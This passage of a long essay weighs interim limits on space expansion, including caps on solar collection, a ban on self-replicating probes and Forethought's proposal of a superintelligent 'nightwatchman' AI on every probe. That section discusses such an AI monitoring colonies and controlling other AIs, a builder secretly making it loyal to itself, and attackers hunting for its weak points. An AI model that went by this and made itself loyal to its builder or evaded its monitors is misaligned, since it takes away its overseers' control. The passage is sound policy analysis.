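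A good interim restraint would be strict about dismantling large bodies, because dismantling a planet is irreversible. It could be more relaxed about collecting sunlight, provided the collectors were removable and their owners gained no permanent right to the place they occupied. Sunlight that nobody collects today is lost, but collecting it doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply, and an operator can switch off a collector or hand it over.

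### Whether others would see a swarm being built

Astronomers and amateurs would see large satellites around Earth whether or not the owner declared them. Starmind's satellites are to be 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The FCC requires reports twice a year on how many are in orbit and how many have re-entered the atmosphere. Forethought describes orbital data centres as unusually easy to observe, though observers would find it much harder to tell what the chips were computing.

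A large swarm around the Sun would also be hard to hide, because its collectors would warm up and give off infrared light. Mercury intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, nearly the same amount as Earth, since it is smaller but closer to the Sun. A swarm at the power cap would therefore be about as bright in the infrared as a planet. If astronomers noticed it at 1% of that brightness, it would still need nearly 38 doublings to surround the Sun, which would take about 25 years at one doubling every eight months.

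The early stage is easier to conceal. A one-gigawatt plant on Mercury would add less than a hundred-millionth to the heat the planet already gives off, and Mercury is awkward to observe from Earth because it always appears close to the Sun. Other governments would see the cargo leave, but they might not know whether it was for a research station or the first factory. Inspectors aboard the cargo ships, or sensors at each landing site, could establish this more cheaply than any telescope. The restraint would have to provide for these inspectors or sensors before the first launch, since a government with a growing swarm would have less reason to accept monitoring.

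### Who would lose light or room

Around Earth, the main problem is crowding. Forethought estimates that SpaceX's proposed million satellites would be roughly 50 times the number now in all orbits, and that many would use the sun-synchronous orbits best suited to solar power. Those orbits already contain a lot of debris. A later operator could still enter them legally but would have to avoid the satellites already there, and a chain of collisions could make these orbits unusable for everyone.

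Solar collectors closer to the Sun can shade those further out. Covering the whole Sun at Mercury's distance takes about a seventh of the area needed at Earth's distance, so an operator could cut off its rivals with much less material than they had used. It could do this without claiming any territory, and the Outer Space Treaty does not mention sunlight. Article II's ban on appropriation by use and Article IX's duty of due regard might apply, but the COPUOS drafts include a phrase that would exclude solar energy from the definition of a space resource, which would make either argument harder.

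Earth is also further out than the swarm, so a complete swarm would leave it without daylight. Earth might not freeze, because collectors have to release the energy they absorb and some of it would reach Earth as infrared, but plants cannot grow on infrared. If a rule allowed operators to capture one eighth of the Sun's light, an evenly spread swarm would make daylight an eighth dimmer, enough to noticeably affect farming. The operators could leave a moving gap so that Earth kept its full sunlight, but everyone on Earth would then depend on them to keep it open. A ban on shading Earth should be easy to agree on, and governments could adopt it separately from any limit on how much sunlight is captured.

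### What a cap would cost

Critics can object that any cap wastes an enormous resource. The Sun's full output could support more people, more research and better medicine than anyone can now plan for. Musk makes a similar case, writing that orbital data centres will fund "self-growing bases on the Moon". Moving industry off Earth could also spare land and reduce pollution.

Most of this is an objection to a permanent cap. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a 20-year pause gives up about four billionths of its remaining light. That small loss doesn't make up for the harm to people who would have lived longer with the extra research, and they have the strongest complaint against a long delay. But the first 10,000-fold increase in energy would probably bring most of the benefits to anyone alive today, and a cap of 170,000 terawatts would allow that whole increase.

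Such a cap would not interfere with SpaceX's published plans. At a constant 1,000 terawatts a year, the most ambitious rate in those plans, the company would take 170 years to reach the cap. If its lunar factories doubled their output every year after reaching that rate, the company would reach the cap in seven to eight years.

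## A ban on launching self-replicating probes

Some researchers propose that nobody be allowed to send a self-replicating probe out of the solar system until governments agree or the sender meets certain conditions. No treaty contains such a rule. The rule would apply before launch because governments could not inspect or shut down a probe that was copying itself at another star, though they could still do so with a lunar factory, even after it had doubled its output for eight years.

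### How a probe would copy itself

John von Neumann's self-copying machine has four parts: a factory that makes components from raw material, a controller that runs the factory, a set of instructions describing the whole machine, and a copier for the instructions. The controller follows the instructions to build a new machine, and the copier duplicates them without interpreting them, so that the new machine has its own set. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

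*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes how a spacecraft could copy itself in another star system. Ellery is a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada.

1. **Arrival.** The probe brakes and finds asteroids or small moons.
2. **Mining.** Robots dig up metal and silicate rock, and collect water and carbon from darker asteroids.
3. **Manufacture.** Chemical plants refine these into a short list of materials, such as iron, nickel, aluminium, glass and silicone plastic. 3D printers turn the materials into parts, and robots assemble them.
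4. **Copying the control system.** The factory builds a new computer, and the copier writes the instructions into its memory.
5. **Onward launch.** The new probe leaves for another star. At a tenth of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing a billionth of a gram would hit it with roughly the energy of a pistol bullet, so it needs a shield.

The probe has to do all of this with local materials and energy. If it cannot make one essential part, it can copy itself only until its supply of that part runs out.

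### Three designs and what engineers can make today

Robert Freitas published the first design for a self-replicating probe in 1980. Its payload was a 450-tonne robotic factory that would grow to full capacity after landing, with excavators, chemical processors, assembly robots, warehouses and "wardens" for repairs. The factory would travel on an enlarged version of Daedalus, a British concept for a 54,000-tonne fusion starship, and the enlarged ship would use fuel from Jupiter's atmosphere.

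*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a probe of less than 100 kilograms that copies about 70% of its own mass. It prints its mechanical parts from metal powder and a binder, both from asteroids. The computers, solar cells and lasers come from Earth, and the first probe carries spare sets for its descendants. It cannot leave the solar system, because it runs on sunlight and asteroids contain too little uranium and thorium to fuel a reactor. Borgue and Hein thought someone could launch such a probe within ten years, but that full replication was beyond the AI and 3D printing of 2020.

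Ellery wants to replace the chips from Earth with vacuum tubes, the bulky components that computers used before transistors. A probe could make the tubes from a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, without the tightly controlled conditions that chip factories need.

| Part | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| Structural parts | Printers on Earth make them from metal and plastic, and one on the International Space Station began making plastic parts in 2016 |
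| Electric motors | Ellery's team has printed one, but with wound coils and some assembly by hand |
| Computers | Nobody can make chips from asteroid material, and Ellery's team had not yet printed its vacuum tubes in 2022 |
| Solar cells | Printers can make some types, but the printers are heavy and hard to copy |
| Mining | Japanese and American spacecraft have brought back small asteroid samples |
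| Interstellar propulsion | Only designs exist |

"Imminent" is therefore too strong. Printing a motor is an achievement, but building a factory that makes all its own parts unattended is much harder. Borgue and Hein's doubts about AI have become outdated faster than their doubts about manufacturing, and AI that is good enough at engineering might also solve the manufacturing problems.

The likely order in which self-replication and interstellar propulsion arrive matters more for a ban than the date. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects practical interstellar propulsion within about half a century and thinks self-replication may come first. If it does, governments will see factories copying themselves on the Moon before anyone can send one to another star. The first factory to copy itself without parts from Earth would be a clearer trigger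 for a restraint than the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Crossing the galaxy

If every probe makes one copy and both keep replicating, the number of probes doubles each generation. After 37 doublings there would be about 137 billion, more than one for each of the 100 billion or so stars in a typical galaxy. Ellery assumes two copies per probe, so the population triples, and calculates that 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes in total.

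Distance slows this down. Ellery takes a typical flight to last 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, which covers ten light years. After 24 such flights the furthest probe is only 240 light years from home, in a region that contains about 230,000 stars at the local density. The probes would run out of nearby stars long before there were 424 billion of them, and from then on only those at the edge could find new ones. Ellery allows for this and bases his estimate on the width of the galaxy:

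100,000 light years ÷ 0.1 light years per year = 1 million years

Other estimates are longer, mostly because they assume slower ships or longer stops. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates about 10 million years at 1% of the speed of light. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites a range from 4 million to 300 million years. All of these times are short compared with the galaxy's age of over 10 billion years.

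### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

The argument for restraint grew out of a dispute about whether extraterrestrials exist. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth because there are none in the galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by reasoning that any advanced civilisation could fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes after building only the first few. If such civilisations existed, he argued, their probes would already be here.

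Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. They argued that a copying error might produce a probe that multiplied past its limits until it had turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes, or one that came back and destroyed its makers.

Sagan and Newman's argument is a weak explanation of why no probes are here, because it requires every civilisation to hold back for as long as it lasts, while Tipler's requires only one to launch. It is much better as advice to a civilisation that has not yet launched, because the danger it describes does not depend on what anyone else decides.

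Tipler had already considered that danger in his original paper, and answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions that stop a faulty copy from working at all. Wiley supports him by comparing probes with human cells. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion acts of copying. The cells of a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, or 100,000 times as often, and many people never get cancer. Even if probes copied themselves no more reliably than cells, they would therefore run a far lower risk than one person does.

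The comparison with cancer leaves out the immune system and the fact that a cancer dies with its host. A body finds and kills most abnormal cells because they are all in one place, but probes many light years apart could not police one another in the same way.

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that some mutant probes might prey on the others and slow their spread. Wiley doubts this because the predators would also have to stop to build copies, and could rarely catch prey moving away at full speed.

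### Copy limits and error correction

Ellery proposes several safeguards. The probe would keep its control program in read-only memory, so that it could not learn to override its instructions. It would carry several copies of the program and check them against one another. It would also have a replication limit, like the limit on how many times a human cell can divide. By Ellery's formula, a limit of ten generations would result in about 89,000 probes instead of 424 billion.

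The last safeguard is error correction. One scheme he mentions, the Golay code, stores every 12 bits of instructions as 23 bits and can repair up to three wrong bits in each block. Suppose, to take invented figures, that copying flips one bit in a million and that the instructions are a trillion bits long. The repair fails if four bits in the same block flip, and there are 8,855 ways to choose four bits out of 23:

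8,855 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ ≈ 9 × 10⁻²¹

The instructions fill about 83 billion blocks, so the chance of an uncorrected error in a whole copy is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over 424 billion copies, that would produce about 300 faulty probes. If copying flipped one bit in ten million instead, the expected number would fall to 0.03. Accidental mutation therefore looks like a problem engineers could solve, especially as Ellery expects most faulty probes to simply break down.

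Deliberate change is harder to prevent. A government that wanted a fast replicator could leave out the copy limit. Ellery also says that probes will never become obsolete, because their owners can broadcast new designs to them. Such updates conflict with read-only control. A probe that accepts upgrades from its owners might also accept one that removes its limits, whoever sends it.

### Consent or proof

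The clause in MacAskill's Forethought essay would require international agreement or a scientific purpose for travel beyond the solar system. It could also cover claims to own anything there.

The scientific exception could permit self-replicating probes, the machines that most need restraint. Researchers have proposed them mainly as a cheap way to explore, so a sender could truthfully describe one as a scientific mission. Russia's surveys off Antarctica rely on a similar ambiguity. Limiting the exception to craft that cannot copy themselves would remove most of this loophole and still allow successors to NASA's Voyager probes, which launched in 1977 and left the solar system decades later.

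The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt defends a stricter condition in his book *The Case Against The Stars* (2026). He argues that people should not begin any effectively irreversible expansion into space until someone has demonstrated robust constraints on the suffering it could cause. The condition covers von Neumann probes, independent colonies that could expand further, and probes that seed other worlds with microbes. It does not cover settlement within the solar system, which he thinks governments may be able to control more reliably.

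MacAskill's restraint ends when enough governments agree to end it, even if they agree on something reckless. Peppiatt's restraint ends only when someone demonstrates how a probe's distant descendants would behave over a million years, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that. His condition could therefore make the ban permanent, unless governments also decided how much evidence was enough and who would judge it.

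### A lunar factory, a slow probe and a fast replicator

A ban on "self-replicating machines" would be too broad, because a factory that copied some of its own equipment might be useful and, with inspectors on site, fairly safe. NASA studied a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, and SpaceX's planned lunar factories would make solar panels.

| | Lunar factory | Slow scientific probe | Fast replicator |
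|---|---|---|---|
| Where it can go | Nowhere by itself | One star, or a few | Any star in range |
| What it can copy | Some of its equipment | Nothing, or a fixed number of probes | All of itself, without limit |
| How its owners could stop it | In person | By radio, after a delay | Possibly not at all |
| A reasonable rule | Inspection | Consent before launch | A ban |

The number of copies each probe makes is a poor criterion for deciding which probes to ban. Ivliev describes slow expansion in which each probe makes two or three others, and calls it bounded growth because the senders can audit the probes and shut them down. But each probe in Ellery's galaxy-filling fleet also makes just two copies. A limit on generations, or a shutdown order that the probes obey, is what bounds the growth.

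The probe's speed affects whether such an order would arrive in time. If the owners changed their minds a year after launch, a radio signal would take about six weeks to catch a probe travelling at 10% of the speed of light, but 99 years to catch one travelling at 99%.

The most practical threshold may be whether a machine can make its own computers. Chips weigh little, so an operator in the solar system saves little by making them in space. Borgue and Hein estimate that a probe that copies 70% of its mass repays its extra launch cost after about 17 copies, compared with five copies at 80% and four at 90%. A rule that replicators must use chips from Earth would therefore add little to industry's launch costs, and inspectors could count the chips. A probe that left with ten sets could have at most ten descendants, whatever its software. If Ellery's vacuum tubes worked, probes could make computers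 without chips from Earth, so governments might want to restrict that research first.

### What a delay costs

The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so some galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today will be out of reach next year. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. The region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about three times the share of the radius:

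3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

With Ord's figure, a delay of 10,000 years costs

10,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 0.000002

or two millionths of what is reachable. A million-year delay costs a fiftieth of one per cent.

The same loss looks enormous in absolute terms. Ellery cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay loses about 10¹⁴ potential human lives, or about 3 × 10²⁵ over 10,000 years. But anyone who counts lives this way should care even more about whether settlement goes well. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies people reach, a 10,000-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the expected value of what they do there by more than two parts in a million. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

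The larger risk of waiting is that humanity might go extinct in the meantime. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of a one in 100 million chance each year that an asteroid causes human extinction. Over 10,000 years, that becomes a one in 10,000 chance, fifty times the loss from receding galaxies. This excludes the risks from war, engineered diseases and AI.

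### Hanson's and Ćirković's objections

Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would need a stifling world authority. The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument. He says irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices by many people add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to undo. To prevent this for centuries, a government would have to control far more of life than it would to prevent a nuclear war. He also argues that people would get used to a static world and come to prefer it, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

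A launch ban covers only a tiny part of what Hanson describes. He concedes that governments might manage to "slow change in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important actions, and interstellar launches fit that description well. This is a better answer than one reply in the discussion, which is that people could presumably live with a static society again because most of human history was static by modern standards. That reply offers little comfort to anyone who values growth. Hanson's worry about a veto still applies, because he fears arrangements like the Antarctic mining ban, which one state can preserve by refusing to ratify a change. An expiry date would avoid that problem, though it could fall at a bad time.

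Ćirković was replying to a 2018 article by the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued that settlers would diverge into different species and fight endless wars. Ćirković answers that people will diverge on Earth too, as they alter their bodies and minds, so preventing divergence would require suppressing freedom everywhere. He also argues that a natural disaster will eventually kill off a species that lives on only one planet, and that if humans stay on Earth, any other intelligent species will take the resources and fill the universe with its own values.

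These are good arguments against giving up space forever, but they are much weaker against a temporary ban on self-replicating probes. Such a ban would allow cities on Mars and in orbit, which would protect humanity from an asteroid strike on Earth. Ćirković himself insists on distinguishing settlement of the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours, from settlement of the galaxy, and criticizes Torres for conflating them. Settlements within the solar system would not protect anyone from a passing neutron star or black hole, but that danger is very unlikely. Aliens have had billions of years to take the nearby stars, and the ban would make a difference only if they arrived while it was in force.

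### One early launch

Opponents can also object that a ban fails if even one actor breaks it, and many may eventually be able to. Ivliev calculates that a ten-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half a day. Losses would increase the energy needed for a launch, but the energy requirement alone would not stop a rich company.

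Suppose that there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody launches in secret. The chance that nobody has done so is:

| Length of the ban | Chance of no breach |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 98% |
| 100 years | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 37% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% |

That level of risk could be acceptable for a ban of a few decades, but not for a long reflection lasting thousands of years. Waiting 10,000 years seems to let very few galaxies recede out of reach, but enforcement would probably fail long before then unless the risk of a breach became far smaller.

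The first party to break the ban would not necessarily keep its lead. If someone launches a probe at 10% of the speed of light and a rival launches one a century later at 50%, the rival's probe overtakes after another 25 years, only 12.5 light years from Earth. An early probe keeps its lead only if it is close to the fastest that anyone can build. But the rival would also have broken the ban, and others would probably follow. A ban should therefore include a plan for responding to a breach, such as a joint mission to intercept the first probe, so that governments have an alternative to launching their own fleets. Forethought's proposed AI supervisors would also help to police the stars that authorised craft reached first.

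### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson dislikes the long reflection, but he also wrote one of the best-known accounts of what could happen without any coordination. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a wave of settlement in which small craft, or "seeds", land at star systems, grow colonies and send out more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty system, so the first seed to arrive gets it.

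A colony that grows for longer can afford more seeds, though most of them die on the way. For a colony to replace itself at the front, at least one seed has to survive:

seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive ≥ 1

Suppose a colony waits 50 years and launches 1,000 seeds to stars ten light years away. They travel at half the speed of light, so the flight takes 20 years, and one in 500 survives. The colony has two successors, and its line advances ten light years every 70 years. A neighbouring colony launches after 45 years, when it can launch only 500 seeds. It has one successor, but its line advances ten light years every 65 years. After 7,000 years, the neighbour's line is about 77 light years ahead and is claiming the new stars.

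Any colony with seeds to spare can get ahead by launching them earlier or sending them further, and the others fall behind. The colonization front stabilizes only when each colony there has, on average, exactly one surviving successor. By then the leading colonies are putting all the resources they can into speed. Colonists who would have preferred to build something lasting at each star are no longer at the front, however many there were at the start.

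Hanson's model explicitly assumes that colonists' values vary or change, that each colony is free to act on its own, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to work. With ten-light-year flights, crossing the galaxy would take thousands of generations, which is enough. *Space races* contrasts this with settlement by long-range probes, which involves few generations and uses limited resources, so competition would have less time to change behaviour. Ellery's error correction would also weaken selection within a fleet, because exact copies do not vary. However, it would not reduce competition between an American fleet and a Chinese one, or between two companies, if one design was faster.

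A less famous result in the same paper is that, in the cases Hanson could solve, colonists whose preferences suit them to win the race do not launch while their home economy is still growing at an increasing rate, because waiting lets them send many more seeds later. He infers that such colonists would not leave our solar system until growth had begun to slow. So during an intelligence explosion, even an ambitious state might lose little by promising to stay in the solar system, provided it trusted its rivals to do the same.

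Hanson wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A launch ban is an attempt to start that coordination while everyone who could send a probe still lives in one solar system, where radio messages arrive within hours.

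## A guardian AI on every interstellar probe

A launch ban would have to end before anyone could settle other stars, and governments would then need a way to enforce rules on settlers they cannot reach. In August 2026 Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short universal code wherever the probe settled. The code would require settlers to respect property rights and forbid anything that might destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that protects people and property, enforces contracts and does little else. A supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that also includes a scheme for dividing up space, mentions the idea briefly, and Forethought notes that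 other people had similar ideas earlier.

### Why punishment from a distance fails

On Earth, a government can usually punish a crime after it happens, but that gets harder as messages take longer. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. A radio message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

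Suppose colonists ten light years away start building a forbidden weapon. Earth finds out ten years later and immediately sends a force at half the speed of light, which takes another 20 years to arrive. If the colony's industry doubles every year, it will have grown about a billionfold (2³⁰) by then. Between galaxies, the delay would be millions of years. Colonies closer to the offender could act sooner, but each would have a reason to strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to others.

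Distance also undermines ordinary bargains. In Forethought's example, a person on Earth and a person in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to spend resources on something the other values. If the person in Andromeda cheats, the one on Earth keeps honoring the deal for two million years before finding out. Rules therefore have to be enforceable locally, preferably by preventing violations.

### From launch to colony

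Forethought describes the proposal as a sketch. It would work roughly like this:

1. **Delay.** Governments hold back launches until people have reflected on the code and agreed on it. They might also wait until technology is close to its limits, so that they know which dangers the nightwatchmen have to prevent.
2. **Arrival.** The nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over the colony. It monitors heavy industry, and it makes sure that any new superintelligent AI is either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it.
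3. **Enforcement.** It checks how the colonists use computers and other resources, and stops anything the code forbids.
4. **Onward launches.** No probe may leave without a copy of the nightwatchman. Each must also obey limits on racing, so that colonies don't waste resources on reaching the next star first.
5. **Updates.** The nightwatchman changes its rules when a legitimate authority tells it to, for example after a vote or the discovery of a new danger.

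Colonists could also ask nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between star systems. Forethought is less sure about letting them collect taxes for public goods, such as defence against aliens.

Slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves could leave without a nightwatchman. The requirement would start with the first probe that could win a race for territory or cause a disaster on a galactic scale, but nobody knows how capable that probe would have to be. Forethought warns against sending nightwatchmen later, because a colony might outrun or overpower them. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone worries less about very early missions, which faster ships could overtake, though he concedes that the settlers might be hard to dislodge. He still wants a ban on interstellar travel until someone works out how to govern it.

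Other governments would have to inspect the guardian AI before launch. If the builder had secretly made the AI loyal to itself, the builder would control every colony the AI reached.

### Waste, galactic disasters and suffering

A colony could harm others by burning most of the resources it found in order to reach new stars sooner, as in Hanson's model of the cosmic commons. Forethought admits the scale of the waste is unclear, because nobody knows how quickly a colony could harvest a star's energy and use it for launches.

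A colony could also start a disaster that spread across the galaxy. Forethought calls this the vulnerable universe hypothesis, a name modelled on Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which concerns a level of technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation. Stone lists ten such dangers and gives his best guesses about each. These are five of them:

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
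|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines that attack civilisations | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay, a change in the laws of physics that spreads at nearly the speed of light | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone assumes that he has named fewer than half of the real dangers.

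The remaining harm is extreme suffering. Forethought fears that a cruel or misguided colony could cause far more of it than factory farming does on Earth. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, that advantage would protect peaceful colonies from conquest but also prevent outsiders from helping the victims of a bad one. Stone thinks attackers will have the advantage in the long run because destructive power tends to outgrow defences. Outsiders could then stop a cruel colony, but any colony could also destroy its neighbours.

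### Why more settlements mean more chances of disaster

Settling many planets protects humanity from local disasters, such as an asteroid strike. Stone argues that it has the opposite effect on disasters that spread, because any one settlement could start them. If each of N settlements independently has a chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at one in a million over a settlement's whole history, the results are:

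| Settlements | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If each of a galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars had a settlement, p would have to be about one in ten trillion to keep the total risk at 1%.

This only works if p is above zero. If physics rules out a disaster, no number of settlements can cause it, so if there is a 25% chance that it is possible, the total risk is at most 25%. The formula also assumes that settlements behave independently. Settlements that began with the same AI systems and values might all avoid a dangerous experiment for the same reason, at least until those systems and values diverged.

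The same arithmetic applies to the nightwatchmen. Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures over the whole future should be far below one. For a single galaxy, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 100 billion. Nobody could establish that by testing, so designers would have to rely on mathematical proof. The standard is looser if a failure matters only where somebody tries to exploit it. If one colony in a million ever tried, there would be 100,000 attempts, and a failure rate of one in ten million per attempt would keep the total risk at about 1%. But people trying to defeat a nightwatchman would look for its weakest point, which makes their chance of success hard to estimate.

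### How speculative vacuum decay is

Vacuum decay requires new physics, unlike self-replicating weapons and extreme suffering. Physicists call the lowest-energy state of nature's fields the vacuum. Ours may be a "false" vacuum, which is stable for now but could fall to a lower-energy state. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the two states to valleys separated by a hill, which a field could cross by quantum tunnelling. A large enough bubble of the lower state would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

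Damon Binder, in *Destroying the universe*, puts the chance that we live in a false vacuum at around 90%, but the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger its decay at only about 25%. He considers two routes. One uses the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and he gives it a 10% chance. The other depends on unknown physics of quantum gravity, and he gives it 16%. Treating them as independent:

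1 − (0.90 × 0.84) ≈ 0.24

The Higgs route would take less energy than an electric kettle uses in a second. But it would require putting a huge number of Higgs particles into one exact quantum state within a minuscule space, and Binder sees no reliable way to do it. Tiny black holes could also set off the decay, but making them with existing methods would require a particle accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

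Physicists disagree widely about the odds. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 experts and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is false and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that some technology could trigger its decay. Answers to the second question were split, with 11 of the 20 respondents giving zero and five giving 90% or more. Some of those who answered zero argued that the decay would already have happened naturally if anything could trigger it. Binder replies that cosmic rays have produced collisions between two particles at very high energies, but that the engineered collisions of many particles that a civilisation might attempt have never occurred in nature.

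The 25% estimate is a personal judgement built on several guesses, but it is too high to ignore when the possible loss is most of the reachable universe. It doesn't show that every star needs a guard against vacuum decay. If the experiment required galaxy-scale machinery, one rogue star system could not do it alone, and its neighbours would have plenty of time to notice the construction. Preventing suffering and self-replicating weapons is a stronger reason to put a nightwatchman at every star.

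### The drawbacks Forethought concedes

Forethought accepts that the nightwatchman would be a lock-in event. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress. Dangerous people would find a way around it if it was too narrow or too easy to change. The mistake could last a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI could run institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

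Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman is faulty. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 63%, but a single fault then affects only about 1% of colonies. One design is therefore safer against vacuum decay, where a single failure is enough to destroy everything, while many designs are safer against a nightwatchman that becomes a tyrant. Forethought recognises this trade-off but does not resolve it.

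The surveillance would be extensive. Forethought compares it to Bostrom's "freedom tags", wearable monitors for every person, but hopes that nightwatchmen would need to watch only large industrial sites. That may be enough to catch somebody building a weapon or a starship, but it is less likely to reveal the suffering of digital minds, because a computer running miserable minds may look just like one running happy minds. A nightwatchman would have to examine the computation itself, which might amount to reading the minds' thoughts.

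Forethought says that no government should have such power today. It supports the proposal only if AI systems can be built that provably enforce the narrow code and nothing else, and it would "probably oppose" the proposal without strong guarantees of that. This condition is right, but it may not be sufficient. A proof can show that a system follows its specification, but not that the specification defines extreme suffering correctly.

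### Whether this is still an interim restraint

Only the delay before launch is clearly interim, because governments could lengthen it, shorten it or reconsider its purpose. Once the probes leave, their guardian AIs enforce rules that are narrow in scope but probably permanent.

The rule on property makes the settlement broader than it looks. A nightwatchman cannot stop colonists from taking what belongs to others until somebody has decided who owns what, and that decision is a large part of what an interim restraint on space claims is meant to postpone. Forethought leaves open how people should make it.

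Updates are only a limited remedy. In a galaxy 100,000 light years across, collecting votes and sending out the result could take up to 200,000 years, depending on where the votes were counted. Colonies near the centre would follow a new rule long before distant ones heard of it. As the universe expanded, the furthest settlements would eventually stop receiving messages. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers because scientists should have found most of them before the first launch, but changes in moral views are harder to complete by then.

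MacAskill recommends in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that major new institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them, but the nightwatchman has no such clause. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after settlers had reached every available star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Neighbouring groups of galaxies would take roughly 100 billion years to drift that far apart. Stars within a galaxy would stay together, so a disaster could still spread among them, and nothing would protect anyone from suffering after the shutdown. By contrast, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a guardian for Earth that would block premature claims to space, and the major powers could retire it by consensus.

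Forethought's best defence is that the alternatives would lock in even more. Having a single wise AI make every important decision in each star system, for instance, would leave the inhabitants far less freedom. Letting settlers leave without supervision would also be irreversible. This is fair, but it is a better argument for a longer delay than for any particular code, since waiting loses so little of the reachable universe.

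A more limited guardian could extend the restraint to another star without deciding as many questions for the colonists. It would let them live as they liked but block onward launches until a message from the solar system lifted the ban. It would do nothing about suffering within the colony, and its designers would still have to decide how it should respond if the messages stopped. If it kept blocking launches, a catastrophe on Earth would make the ban permanent. If it allowed them after a set period of silence, colonists could free themselves by jamming the receiver.

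## Releasing space resources in stages and holding the rest in trust

Guardian AIs leave open the question of who owns space resources. Governments could settle it by dividing up the whole reachable universe before the first launch. Or they could allocate a small part and put the rest in trust. A trustee would then control the rest but have to manage it for the benefit of others, roughly as the International Seabed Authority does with seabed minerals.

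### What a trust would have to settle

A trust over space needs a trustee, a definition of its beneficiaries, limits on the trustee's powers and a rule for ending it. Most of the beneficiaries have not been born, which complicates both defining them and ending the trust. In English law, the beneficiaries of a private trust can end it early if they are all adults and all agree. Unborn beneficiaries cannot agree, so the founders of a space trust would have to specify another way to end it, such as a fixed date or a vote of the people then alive.

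An ordinary trustee may not buy the trust's property for itself. A space trustee would need a similar ban, and a second ban on using up anything irreplaceable. It could still license research, or rent out a site for a fixed term and pay the rent into a common fund. It would also have to stop squatters. The main difficulty with the idea is that a trustee with enough power to keep a major power off an asteroid could also take the asteroid for itself.

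### The scheme in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a plan for dividing up space. The project, a group of forecasters, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation for handling advanced AI. In the scenario, the United States and China agree not to race, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover the rest of the universe. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because it worried that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

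Forethought and several forum commentators describe the main terms:

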